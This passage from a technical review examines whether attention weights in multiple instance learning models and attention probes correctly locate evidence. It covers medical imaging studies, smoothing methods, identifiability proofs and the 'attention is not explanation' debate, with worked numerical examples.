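Ilse and colleagues first tested their attention layer on bags of handwritten digits, where a bag was positive if it contained a 9. In the example they print, a bag of 13 digits, every 9 has a high weight. They then tested it on 100 images of colon tissue, where a bag was positive if it contained the nucleus of at least one epithelial cell, the cell type in which colon cancer originates. They report a substantial match between the heatmap and the actual epithelial cells, and support this with example images rather than a score.

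This task was easier than finding a concept in a frozen network because the network that produced the patch features was not frozen, and each patch was centred on a nucleus that someone had already marked. The model had to choose among these nuclei but didn't have to find them, much like the probe that classifies names and dates already marked as entities.

### Attention scored against lesion masks

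A later study of eye disease does provide numbers. In *An Interpretable Multiple-Instance Approach for the Detection of referable Diabetic Retinopathy*, Papadopoulos, Topouzis and Delopoulos (2021) trained a model to recognise retinal damage from diabetes that is serious enough for a referral. They used the same type of attention layer as Ilse and colleagues and trained on about 28,000 labelled photographs. They started the feature network, a ResNet-18, from ImageNet weights and kept training it along with the attention layer, so it was not frozen either.

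The maps were tested on 80 photographs from another dataset, in which experts had outlined every lesion. The photographs were cut into about 260,000 overlapping patches, and a patch counted as positive if it contained even one lesion pixel. The table shows how well a patch's attention weight predicts whether it contains a lesion. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which for random scores would roughly equal the proportion of patches that are positive.

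| Lesion | Share of patches | AUC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microaneurysms | 37% | 0.760 | 0.611 |
| Haemorrhages | 30% | 0.745 | 0.528 |
| Exudates | 37% | 0.749 | 0.591 |
| Any of these | 60% | 0.800 | 0.869 |

The 0.869 is far higher than the other precision-recall figures mostly because positive patches are more common when all lesion types count. The gain over random scores is 0.27 for lesions of any kind and 0.22 to 0.24 for the separate types. The rows for separate types are also a strict test, because a patch with a haemorrhage counts as a mistake in the row for exudates, although both are signs of the disease and training did not distinguish them.

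An AUC of 0.800 means that when a patch with a lesion is compared with a patch without one, the patch without a lesion has the higher weight one time in five. That is good enough to show a doctor where to look, but not to outline the lesions. Papadopoulos and colleagues also plotted attention against the share of each patch that lesions cover, and found a positive trend in the nine images they show, with outliers. They suggest that a small lesion with a characteristic shape may receive more attention than a large one.

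When the model wrongly flagged an image for referral, the attention usually fell on something that resembled a lesion, such as a tiny dark spot or a bright patch. A map like this can help a specialist see why the model was wrong, but it doesn't locate disease, because the image shows none that needs referral.

### Healthy slides

Zhang and colleagues compared attention maps with their instance probabilities on tumour and healthy slides from CAMELYON-16. In the healthy slides, the attention maps always contained regions that looked strongly positive. The instance probabilities correctly classified most of these regions as negative.

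Rescaling gives some patch on every slide the maximum score, so the attention maps were almost bound to highlight a region on each one. The evidence is also thin, with only five regions from five slides, judged by eye. Zhang and colleagues removed near-neutral patches only from the probability maps, which makes those maps look cleaner. They leave the ResNet-50 that produced the patch features out of their model's size, which suggests that it was frozen.

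### Patch rankings on frozen features

Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Sm*, give the most systematic comparison. They point out that researchers usually measured classification with numbers but judged location by looking at maps. They measured both with numbers, on brain scans with and without bleeding (where each slice is an instance), on prostate biopsies, and on CAMELYON-16. They extracted the features of all patches and slices beforehand with pretrained networks, which therefore stayed frozen.

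For most models, the graded scores are the attention scores before the softmax. Unlike softmax weights, these can all be low on a healthy slide, although training does not directly require this. The table shows results on CAMELYON-16, averaged over five runs. F1 uses some location labels because its threshold is chosen on validation data, while AUC uses none.

| Model | Slide AUC | Patch AUC | Patch F1 |
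|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention (Ilse and colleagues) | 0.956 | 0.819 | 0.766 |
| CLAM | 0.960 | 0.849 | 0.821 |
| DSMIL | 0.947 | 0.760 | 0.654 |
| TransMIL | 0.973 | 0.781 | 0.127 |
| CAMIL | 0.984 | 0.742 | 0.479 |
| SETMIL | 0.715 | 0.615 | 0.134 |
| GTP | 0.748 | 0.442 | 0.037 |
| Plain attention with smoothing | 0.976 | 0.960 | 0.840 |

CAMIL has the best slide AUC in the table, but it ranks patches worse than plain attention does. TransMIL also classifies slides better than plain attention and ranks patches slightly worse. (The table leaves out Zhang and colleagues' model, because the *Sm* paper gives its patch AUC as 0.884 in one place and 0.984 in another.)

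Separate histograms of the attention scores for tumour and healthy patches show how the maps fail. TransMIL gives both kinds of patch low scores. Tumour patches still tend to rank higher, so the AUC is moderate, but a threshold that works on the validation slides detects little of the tumour in the test slides. CAMIL scores tumour patches high but also gives healthy patches medium to high scores, so its maps mark too much healthy tissue as tumour. CLAM scores most healthy patches low, but its scores for tumour patches are spread almost evenly from low to high, so it misses many of them. The AUC doesn't distinguish between these failures, although a pathologist would treat a map that misses tumours differently from one that marks healthy tissue.

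TransMIL, CAMIL, SETMIL and GTP all have transformer layers in which patches exchange information before the pooling. Castro-Macías and colleagues also added such layers to the plain attention model, which gives a cleaner test. On all three datasets, slide classification improved and the ranking of patches got worse:

| Dataset | Whole-image AUC, plain | With transformer | Patch or slice AUC, plain | With transformer |
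|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.889 | 0.910 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
| Prostate | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.768 | 0.760 |
| CAMELYON-16 | 0.956 | 0.984 | 0.819 | 0.781 |

The losses are small, and on CAMELYON-16 the plain model's patch AUC had a standard deviation of 0.074 over the five runs, so any single row is weak evidence. But every row shows a loss. This fits the RoBERTa result, where the positions had also exchanged information before the added attention layer. The standard deviation also shows that the same method can produce a clearly better or worse map depending on how one splits the training data.

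### Smoothing the attention

The last row of the CAMELYON-16 comparison uses a fact about tissue that the slide labels do not contain. A tumour usually covers several adjacent patches, so a patch next to a tumour patch is likely to be tumour as well. Castro-Macías and colleagues turn this into a measure of how much scores differ between neighbours, the Dirichlet energy:

$$E(g) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(g_i - g_j)^2$$

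Here $A_{ij}$ is positive if patches $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and zero otherwise. Their smoothing operator replaces a set of scores $u$ with the scores $g$ that minimise

$$\alpha\,E(g) + (1-\alpha)\sum_i (g_i - u_i)^2$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes neighbours' scores more similar, while a smaller one keeps them closer to the original. Suppose three patches in a row have scores of 0, 3 and 0, $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The operator returns 0.75, 1.5 and 0.75. If all three patches score 3, it leaves them unchanged. An isolated peak here loses half its height, while a patch in the middle of a bright region keeps its score. Solving for the exact result takes too much computation for a large slide, so the method approximates it in ten steps. The model learns $\alpha$ during training.

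The operator can act on the patches' activations before the pooling, on an intermediate step of the attention layer, or on the attention scores themselves. A simpler alternative leaves the model as it is and adds the energy of the scores to the training loss as a penalty. The penalty is not used when the model processes a new slide. The table shows the AUC for ranking slices or patches.

| Method | Brain scans | Prostate | CAMELYON-16 |
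|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 0.806 | 0.768 | 0.819 |
| Penalty in the loss | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.979 |
| Smoothed activations | 0.798 | 0.799 | 0.960 |
| Smoothed intermediate step | 0.806 | 0.792 | 0.922 |
| Smoothed attention scores | 0.811 | 0.802 | 0.819 |

On CAMELYON-16, the improvement is large, from 0.819 to 0.960 or 0.979, and the simple penalty does best. Smoothing also raised the patch AUC of other models there, from 0.760 to 0.960 for DSMIL and from 0.849 to 0.928 for CLAM. On the prostate slides, the gains are about 0.01 to 0.03. On the brain scans, the penalty and the smoothed activations did slightly worse than plain attention. Castro-Macías and colleagues suggest that neighbours are less informative there because the slices of a scan form a simple row.

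They conclude that smooth attention maps are a useful assumption to build into a model. The last row complicates this. Smoothing the attention scores directly gave the smoothest maps of the operator's three versions on CAMELYON-16, with an energy of 0.321, compared with 0.395 for smoothed activations and 0.419 for plain attention. Yet these maps ranked patches no better than plain attention did. A smoother map is therefore not automatically more accurate, and part of the benefit of smoothing activations may come from giving the attention layer less noisy patch features.

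On CAMELYON-16, lower values of $\alpha$ located tumours better and higher values classified slides better, although every value tested beat plain attention. Here too, tuning the model for its predictions would not produce its best map.

Smoothing should work best for large tumours. It affects a metastasis that fills a single patch, or a microaneurysm in the eye, in the same way as the isolated peak in the example. An average over all tumour patches can hide this loss because large tumours contribute most of the patches.

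### Attention with a margin of uncertainty

The methods above give each patch a single attention score. *Probabilistic smooth attention for deep multiple instance learning in medical imaging* (Castro-Macías, Morales-Álvarez and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a normal distribution for each patch, with a mean and variance produced by the network. To classify a slide, the method draws several sets of attention scores from these distributions, makes a prediction with each set, and averages the predictions. A second map shows a patch as uncertain if its score varies a lot between draws.

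Training fits the distributions to the slide labels while keeping them close to a prior that favours similar scores for neighbours. The penalty for departing from the prior includes the Dirichlet energy of the mean scores. With zero variances, only this energy matters, and the method becomes ordinary attention with a smoothness penalty, which the same group had earlier tested on brain scans. To improve on this simpler method for locating tumours, the probabilistic version would therefore have to beat the 0.979 that a penalty of this kind achieved on CAMELYON-16.

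Castro-Macías and colleagues report top predictive performance on three medical datasets in a comparison with eleven other methods. They also say the uncertainty maps can be interpreted in relation to where the illness is. However, these maps show how uncertain the attention scores are, and a patch with a very certain score can still be healthy tissue that the model attends to for some other reason.

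The formula also suggests that the uncertainty depends partly on geometry. If patch $i$ has $D_i$ neighbours, each counting as 1, the part of the cost that involves its variance $v_i$ is

$$D_i v_i - \frac{1}{2}\log v_i$$

which is smallest at $v_i = 1/(2D_i)$. Without any influence from the labels, a patch with eight neighbours would have a variance of 1/16, and one at the edge of the tissue with three neighbours would have a variance of 1/6. The edge would then look more uncertain than the interior even on a slide with no disease. Before reading a bright rim on an uncertainty map as the border of a tumour, one should compare it with the rim that the prior alone would produce.

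## Why correct predictions can come with wrong locations

A model can classify well and still produce a poor map of where the concept is, as CAMIL and the probe on SigLIP did. Older methods had the same problem. Ilse and colleagues cite findings from 2015 that multiple instance learning methods had low accuracy on single instances, and that predictions for those instances differed between methods.

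A probe can predict correctly but point to the wrong location for two reasons. Coarse labels can fit several attention maps equally well, so training does not favor the correct one. A frozen transformer also moves information between positions before the probe receives it. More varied training examples can help with ambiguous labels, but they can't undo this movement.

### Labels that fit several maps

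Sabato and Tishby (2011), in *Multi-Instance Learning with Any Hypothesis Class*, prove that the number of labelled bags needed to learn to predict bag labels grows only logarithmically with bag size. They also give a counterexample showing that bag labels are not always enough to learn to classify instances. If every bag contains both a positive instance and a negative one, then every bag is positive, and no number of bag labels can show which instances are positive. A model that always answers "positive" can therefore label all of these bags correctly without having learned anything about the instances.

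Real datasets contain negative bags too, but the ambiguity returns if two things always occur together. Suppose that every slide with a tumour patch, A, also has a patch of inflamed tissue, B, and that healthy slides have neither. A one-head probe has learned a value of 4 for both patches and 0 for everything else, and A and B together hold 90% of the attention. With zero bias, the output is

$$4a_A + 4a_B = 4 \times 0.9 = 3.6$$

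The output is the same whether A and B each get an attention weight of 0.45, or A gets 0.89 and B gets 0.01, or the reverse. The loss is also the same, because it depends only on the output. One of these maps marks the tumour and another marks the inflammation, and the labels provide no basis for preferring either.

Training still ends with one particular split of the weight, for reasons unrelated to tumours. Under the update rule for freely moving scores, a position's score rises faster if it has more weight. If A starts with a weight of 0.5 and B with 0.3, the weighted average is 3.2, and a positive label raises A's score at a rate of 0.4 and B's at 0.24. With a shared query, the length of the activations matters as well. If the activations are at right angles to each other and the weights start out equal, the score of a patch whose activation is twice as long rises four times as fast.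 Only slides with a tumour but no inflammation, or inflammation but no tumour, could show which of the two the label depends on.

Different attention weights can also give the same output within a single text. Suppose three tokens have the values 4, 2 and 0. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, prove this more generally for attention in transformers. Each head in BERT combines vectors that have only 64 independent numbers. A text of 128 tokens has 128 weights, so even though the weights must add up to one, there are at least 63 independent ways to change them without changing the head's output. Brunner and colleagues subtract the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT's middle layers, this removes the peak at the separator tokens, which are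 attention sinks. However, the network could not produce all of these alternative weights from its queries and keys.

### When bag labels are enough

Under stricter assumptions, bag labels do determine which instances are positive. Peng and Zhang (2019), in *Address Instance-level Label Prediction in Multiple Instance Learning*, assume that instances are independent, that negative instances look the same in positive and negative bags, and that the overall share of negative instances is known. They prove that, under these assumptions, one can estimate a classifier's error on instances without instance labels.

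Suppose 80% of all instances are negative, and a classifier marks 30% of instances as positive. In negative bags, where every mark is a mistake, it marks 15% of instances. Its false positives therefore make up 0.8 × 15% = 12% of all instances. The other 18% it marks are correct. Since 20% of all instances are positive, it misses 2%, and its total error is 12% + 2% = 14%.

Peng and Zhang report that a model trained to minimise this estimate finds positive instances about as well as one trained on instance labels. But they built their bags by sampling images and texts at random, so negative instances look the same in positive and negative bags. This isn't true of the inflamed patch, which is negative but never appears in a healthy slide, so the estimate would count every mark on it as correct. Buggy programs may differ from clean ones in similar ways. For example, if programmers make more mistakes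 in long functions, correct lines from long functions will be more common in buggy programs.

### Shortcuts and parts of objects

Inflammation is at least a plausible sign of disease, but a shortcut predicts the label in the training data without any such connection to the concept. For example, if the pathologists at one hospital circle tumours in ink before scanning the slides, the ink predicts the label. The ink probably also varies less between slides than tumours do, so a probe may learn it more easily. The value at the ink would then be higher than at the tumour, and training would move attention from the tumour to the ink. Test slides from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because they have ink circles too.

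A probe can also classify a photograph correctly by attending to the background when an object has a typical one. The ImageNet experiment with efficient probing suggests that attention probes don't usually rely on backgrounds, but it averages over many images, so it doesn't rule out that they do for particular classes.

Attention can also shrink to one part of the right object. Suppose a photograph of a dog has three positions with equal weights: the head with a value of 5, the body with 2, and the background with 0. The average is 2.33. After a positive label, the rates at which the scores move are proportional to

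$$\tfrac{1}{3}(5 - 2.33) = 0.89, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2 - 2.33) = -0.11, \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(0 - 2.33) = -0.78$$

The body is evidence for a dog, but it loses attention because it is weaker evidence than the average. As the head gains weight, the average rises and the body falls further below it. The bag assumption doesn't prevent this, since one positive instance makes a bag positive. A tumour map can therefore mark the few most typical patches and leave out most of the diseased tissue, even when the slide's label is correct.

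### When the absence of something predicts the label

Under the standard assumption, only the presence of a positive instance can make a bag positive. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built artificial datasets to test whether models follow this assumption. They compare the datasets to software unit tests, which can prove that something is wrong but not that everything is right.

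In Raff and Holt's simplest test, each instance is a list of 16 random numbers. Positive bags contain one to four positive instances, which differ moderately from the background instances. Each negative training bag also contains a marker, an instance with all its numbers near −10. A model can therefore classify the training bags perfectly either by looking for positive instances or by checking that the marker is missing. In the test data, Raff and Holt move the marker from the negative bags to the positive ones. The marker is irrelevant under the bag assumption, so a model that looks for positive instances should do just as well as before, while one that relies on the missing marker will misclassify every bag.

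A one-head probe could easily learn the wrong rule. Suppose it has a bias of 5, assigns a value of −10 to the marker and 0 to everything else, and gives the marker nearly all the attention when it is present. The output is then about −5 for negative training bags and exactly 5 for positive ones. Every prediction is correct, but the output for a positive bag comes entirely from the bias, so no position contributes to it, including the brightest one in the attention map.

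Raff and Holt also designed two harder tests, in which a positive bag must contain two kinds of instance. One test uses the same marker. The other has no marker, but its negative test bags contain 35 to 40 copies of one kind, instead of the one or two in training. This can mislead a model that just adds up evidence. The table shows AUC on the test bags, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | One kind, with marker | Two kinds, with marker | Two kinds, many copies |
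|---|---|---|---|
| mi-Net (highest instance score) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.496 |
| CausalMIL | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.602 |
| Attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.477 |
| TransMIL | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| SIL (gives every instance its bag's label) | 0.998 | 0.732 | 0.180 |

On the simplest test, attention pooling and TransMIL both had a perfect AUC in training and an AUC of zero in testing. They had 100,000 training bags, so a lack of data doesn't explain the result. But attention pooling passed the second test perfectly, although it could have learned the same wrong rule from the marker. So the model's design allows both rules, and which one it learns depends on the data and the course of training. These tests are limited, as SIL's pass shows, because SIL doesn't use the bag assumption at all.

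The tests are artificial. Outside them, using evidence against a concept can be sensible, but it has risks. Raff and Holt point out that attackers have evaded commercial antivirus software by adding harmless content to malicious files.

They recommend starting with mi-Net or CausalMIL. The mi-Net model scores each instance separately and uses the highest score as its prediction for the bag, so one instance always produces the prediction. This prevents it from treating the absence of a marker as evidence, but not from making other mistakes. For example, if the positive slides contain an ink circle, mi-Net can learn to detect the circle without violating the bag assumption.

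### Predictions that use one instance at a time

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, ask when a model that has learned to classify bags has also learned to classify instances. Their main condition is that the prediction for an instance must depend only on that instance. More exactly, information from outside the instance must not allow any prediction rule that the instance alone does not.

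Whether a model meets this condition depends on whether it applies the attention weights before or after classification. Let $p$ be the classifier, and $a_i$ and $h_i$ the weight and activation of instance $i$. Conjunctive pooling classifies each instance before weighting the results. The other designs in the table weight the activations first, so the classifier's input depends on the whole bag. Jang and Kwon tested them on bags of ten handwritten digits, with labels that depend on combinations such as a 3 together with a 5.

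| Design | Output | Meets the condition | AUC, bags | AUC, instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling | $p\big(\sum_i a_i h_i\big)$ | no | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| TransMIL | attention after transformer layers | no | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Additive pooling | $\sum_i p(a_i h_i)$ | no | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| Conjunctive pooling | $\sum_i a_i\, p(h_i)$ | yes | 0.946 | 0.952 |

TransMIL classified bags best but instances worst, barely above chance. Conjunctive pooling was only slightly less accurate on bags and was by far the best on instances. Models such as mi-Net also meet the condition, but only if instances are independent. On bags whose labels depend on combinations of digits, mi-Net reached a macro-F1 score (the average F1 over the labels) of 0.33, compared with 0.77 for attention pooling.

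For a one-head probe, $p$ is a dot product with the value vector and the three formulas are identical, so the probe counts as conjunctive. But its prediction for a position is the value $u_i$, which depends only on that position's activation, while the attention weight $a_i$ also depends on all the other positions through the softmax. On Jang and Kwon's account, someone who wants to classify positions should map the values, although values are unreliable at positions that had little weight in training.

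Jang and Kwon's result doesn't contradict Sabato and Tishby's, because the two papers define success differently. Sabato and Tishby use the label of each bag as the training label for every instance in it. If every bag is positive, then every instance counts as positive, and a model that always predicts "positive" has learned the instances perfectly. Conjunctive pooling therefore doesn't separate tumour from inflammation when the two always occur together, and would give both a high value. The experiments support the condition better than the proofs do. The proof for conjunctive pooling relies on an inequality that requires a limit on how much each instance can change the result, but Jang and Kwon replace that limit with the average error and assume it is about zero.

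*LadderMIL* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tries to meet the condition by training on instances directly. The method takes the 5% of patches with the most attention in each slide, gives them the slide's label, and trains the attention network to classify them one by one. When the slide predictions stop improving, the share is gradually raised to as much as 20%. These labels are all correct on healthy slides, but if a slide has 10,000 patches and 100 are tumour, the top 5% includes at least 400 healthy patches that the method labels as tumour. If attention had settled on the inflamed tissue, the method would label that tissue as tumour too. Wu and colleagues describe the condition as necessary for learning instances, which does not guarantee that the learned locations are right.

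### When activations contain other positions

Jang and Kwon's condition creates a problem for frozen language models. They prove that a model fails the condition if a recurrent network produces its features, because each instance's features then also contain information from earlier instances. They tested this on artificial web traffic records with known relevant time points. A ranking score, which is 1 if those time points rank first, was 0.676 without recurrent features. It fell to 0.523 when the predictions used recurrent features, but rose to 0.714 when only the attention weights used them. So context improved the attention weights but made the prediction at each time point less specific to that time point.

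The same reasoning applies to transformers, where the activation at one token contains information from other tokens. It does not apply to most work on tissue slides. Wu and colleagues describe the usual procedure, which computes each patch's features separately, so no information moves between patches before the attention layer. This may be one reason adding transformer layers to the plain attention model made its patch rankings worse.

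*In Defense of LSTMs for Addressing Multiple Instance Learning Problems* (2019) trains a recurrent network on bag labels and then gives it one instance at a time, so information from other instances can't mix in. The paper reports good accuracy on single cell nuclei from the colon tissue images. This works for a nucleus but not for a wrong loop bound, which is a mistake only in context.

Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in the 12-layer version of BERT. For every activation, they calculated how strongly it responds to a small change in each input token, then divided by the total over all tokens to get each token's share. The median share of the token at the activation's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. Equal shares would have been about 2% each, so the token at that position still has more influence than a typical other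 token. But after the last layer, almost nine tenths of the measured influence comes from other tokens. In the last two layers, one of those other tokens had the largest share for 30% of the activations.

We can still usually tell which token an activation belongs to. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's activations back to the input vectors and picked the closest token in the sentence, which was the right one in 93% of cases. But it isn't safe to read an activation as a description of its token alone. An activation at `return` can be easy to recognise and also contain information about a loop three lines earlier, which a probe for bugs would use.

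Most of the influence comes from nearby tokens, although distant ones gain influence in deeper layers. Because much of the information that moves stays within its line, a map of whole lines should be less distorted than a map of single tokens. These figures come from gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes, not how much information an activation holds. They also come from a small bidirectional model, so they may not apply to current language models.

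In a model that reads from left to right, the wrong loop bound in the example function can affect the activation at every later token, but not at `def`, which comes before it. Whatever the probe found at a highlighted token therefore came from that token or an earlier one. In BERT and most vision transformers, it could have come from anywhere in the input.

A single activation at the end of a program may contain enough information to predict whether the whole program is correct. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes on frozen language models to predict whether the programs they had written were correct. Probes that used the activation at one token did best, with an AUC of up to 0.90, and more elaborate ways of choosing tokens brought no consistent gain. Training an attention probe on the same labels would therefore do little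 to make it attend to the faulty line.

The activations can still contain information about where the fault is. Klassert had a model repair the faulty programs to obtain line labels, then trained separate probes on these labels. Predicting faulty lines across both correct and faulty programs was much harder than judging whether a whole program was faulty. When the program was known to be faulty, the three top-ranked lines included a faulty one in 81% of cases at best. This result means less if the programs are short, since three lines are a third of a nine-line program.

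A small example shows how the mixing can mislead even an accurate map. Suppose one number in each activation represents "wrong loop bound", and that the network has copied this information forwards and strengthened it. The number is 1 at the token `1`, where the mistake is, 0 at `total`, and 1.8 at `return`. A probe uses this number as both the score and the value:

| Token | Score and value | Attention weight | Contribution |
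|---|---|---|---|
| `1` | 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| `total` | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| `return` | 1.8 | 0.62 | 1.11 |

The output is 1.39, so the probe correctly detects a bug. Removing `1` from the probe's weighted sum raises the output to 1.54, which makes the token look like evidence against a bug. But if a programmer corrects the loop bound and runs the network again, the number at all three tokens is 0 and the output falls to 0. The attention map is right about the activations, because the activation at `return` contains the strongest sign of the bug. But a programmer who used the map to decide which code to fix would edit the `return` line, and the function would still add up the wrong numbers.

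## The dispute over attention as an explanation

In the `return` example, the map was at least right about the activations. Since 2019, researchers have disputed whether attention weights reliably show even what the model that computes them relied on. Most of the experiments use small text classifiers, which put an attention layer and a linear classifier on top of a recurrent network such as an LSTM. An attention probe has nearly the same design, but in these classifiers the recurrent network is trained together with the attention layer rather than frozen.

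### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction. They tested this mainly on bidirectional LSTMs trained to classify texts, answer questions, and decide whether one sentence follows from another.

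For the first property, they compared the weights with the gradient of the output with respect to each word and with the change in output when they left the word out. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. Cells with two numbers have one for each class.

| Dataset | LSTM: gradient | LSTM: leaving words out | Simple encoder: gradient |
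|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.31 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08, 0.13 | 0.05, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.42, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.32 | 0.77, 0.75 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.47, 0.38 | 0.44, 0.38 | 0.68, 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means the rankings order just over two thirds of the pairs the same way. On almost every dataset, the two other measures agreed with each other more closely than either agreed with attention.

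The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately, so no information moves between words before the attention layer. In this model, attention agreed much better with both the gradients and the effects of leaving words out. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement is weaker in the LSTM because any word can influence the activation at any position, while the map shows each weight as if it belonged to one word.

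"Attention is not Explanation" holds the attention weights fixed when computing gradients. In a simple model where each word affects only the activation at its own position, and leaving out biases, the gradient score for word $i$ is then proportional to $a_i |u_i|$, where $a_i$ is the attention weight and $u_i$ is the word's signed contribution before weighting. Because the score includes the attention weight as a factor, some agreement between the two is inevitable. In an LSTM, changing one word changes many activations, so the gradient for that word combines effects that pass through many positions. The low correlations between attention weights and gradient scores are therefore good evidence that a weight is a poor guide to the importance of the *word* at its position, but much weaker evidence about the importance of the activation there.

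### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace held a trained model's activations fixed and shuffled its attention weights 100 times for each text. Many predictions hardly changed, even when one word had received most of the weight before shuffling. In a negative film review with high attention on "waste", the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006.

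For each text, Jain and Wallace searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing a classifier's output by at most 0.01. They measured the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of weights and 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In one film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was" and the output stayed at 0.01. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. A few words nearly determine the diagnosis in these notes, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

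Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why shuffling often has so little effect. They write the classifier's output as an attention-weighted sum of the outputs for the single positions, which are the values $u_i$ of a one-head probe. In an ordinary LSTM classifier, most positions alone gave nearly the same prediction as the whole text. If every value is 2, then every set of weights gives 2. More generally, replacing the weights $a_i$ with $a_i'$ can change the output from $f$ to $f'$ by at most

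$$|f' - f| \le (\max_i u_i - \min_i u_i)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |a_i' - a_i|$$

If all the values lie between 1.9 and 2.1, no redistribution of attention can move the output by more than 0.2.

Tutek and Šnajder then trained LSTMs with a penalty that kept each activation close to its word's input vector. Shuffling the attention weights now lowered F1 by 18.0 points instead of 5.0 on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and by 14.6 instead of 3.9 on AG News. With unshuffled weights, the penalty lowered F1 by less than one point. Shuffling had less effect on ordinary LSTMs with more layers. On IMDB, it lowered F1 by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. Tutek and Šnajder call the results on deeper networks preliminary, but they suggest that a probe on a transformer with dozens of layers could also have similar values at every position.

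A probe's values may also be less uniform than those from the LSTMs. The LSTMs were trained on the same labels as the attention layer, so training could encode the answer in every activation, whereas a frozen network was trained without the probe's labels. Since the probe computes all its values, researchers can check how much they vary before interpreting the weights.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, find the correlation experiments convincing but reject the conclusion drawn from alternative weights. They first argue that a trained component computes the weights, and that Jain and Wallace replaced its output separately for every text without showing that any one model could produce all the replacements. They also argue that a different explanation may exist without making the original one wrong. A film review of 179 words has 179 weights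 but only one output, so more than one set of weights would be expected to produce that output.

The second argument supports the claim that the model gave "waste" most of the weight, which is true. But someone who highlights "waste" to explain a prediction usually means that the prediction *depended* on "waste" getting most of the weight. The argument does not support that claim, because the prediction stayed the same when the weight moved.

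Wiegreffe and Pinter propose four tests. The first checks whether a model needs attention at all by training it with equal weights. This lowered F1 by less than 0.01 on AG News and 20 Newsgroups, so they excluded both datasets from the debate. The second measures how much the attention weights vary between models that differ only in their random starting values. The weights were very similar across eight models on SST, but they varied so much on hospital notes from patients without diabetes that finding another set of weights is less surprising there.

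The third test gives an LSTM's attention weights to a small network that processes each word separately. If the weights mark important words, the small network should perform better with them. The fourth test trains a second LSTM classifier, the adversary, to match the first one's predictions while its attention differs as much as possible. A single set of parameters must produce the alternative weights for every text. The table shows F1 on the positive class.

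| Model | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Separate words, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Separate words, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Separate words, the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Separate words, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

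On all four datasets, the small network did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights aren't arbitrary. But an LSTM computes its weights after reading the whole text, so they could carry information about context that the small network cannot get by itself. For example, the LSTM could give "good" a low weight when it follows "not". The test shows that the weights are useful to another model, but not what the LSTM relied on.

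The adversaries' results partly support both sides. On IMDB, one adversary reached an average divergence of 0.615, close to the maximum, with an F1 of 0.905, as good as the original model. So very different maps are possible even when one model has to produce all of them. On the diabetes notes, at a similar divergence of 0.646, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the per-text search had greatly exaggerated how easily the weights can change, but also that anyone looking for the one faithful account of a prediction should hesitate. Their adversary also learned a new LSTM, with new activations, so it doesn't show that the *same* activations allow two very different maps, which is what matters for a probe on a frozen network.

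### Removing the most attended positions

A weaker requirement is that attention should rank the activations correctly. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested this by setting some attention weights to zero and rescaling the rest. They left the activations unchanged, so their test measures the same removal effect that one can calculate for a probe. Their classifiers sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes.

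Some of these classifiers attend to whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. Serrano and Smith compared removing the most attended sentence with removing a random one. In 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the predicted class. When only one did, it was usually the removal of the most attended sentence. The most attended sentence was therefore decisive more often than a random one, but still seldom.

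The next test removed positions one at a time, from the top of a ranking down, until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In every model with an encoder, ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight worked better than ranking by the weights themselves. The gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Models that attended to single words after a recurrent encoder often kept their prediction until a large share of the words had been removed. Models without an encoder needed far fewer removals, and for them the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

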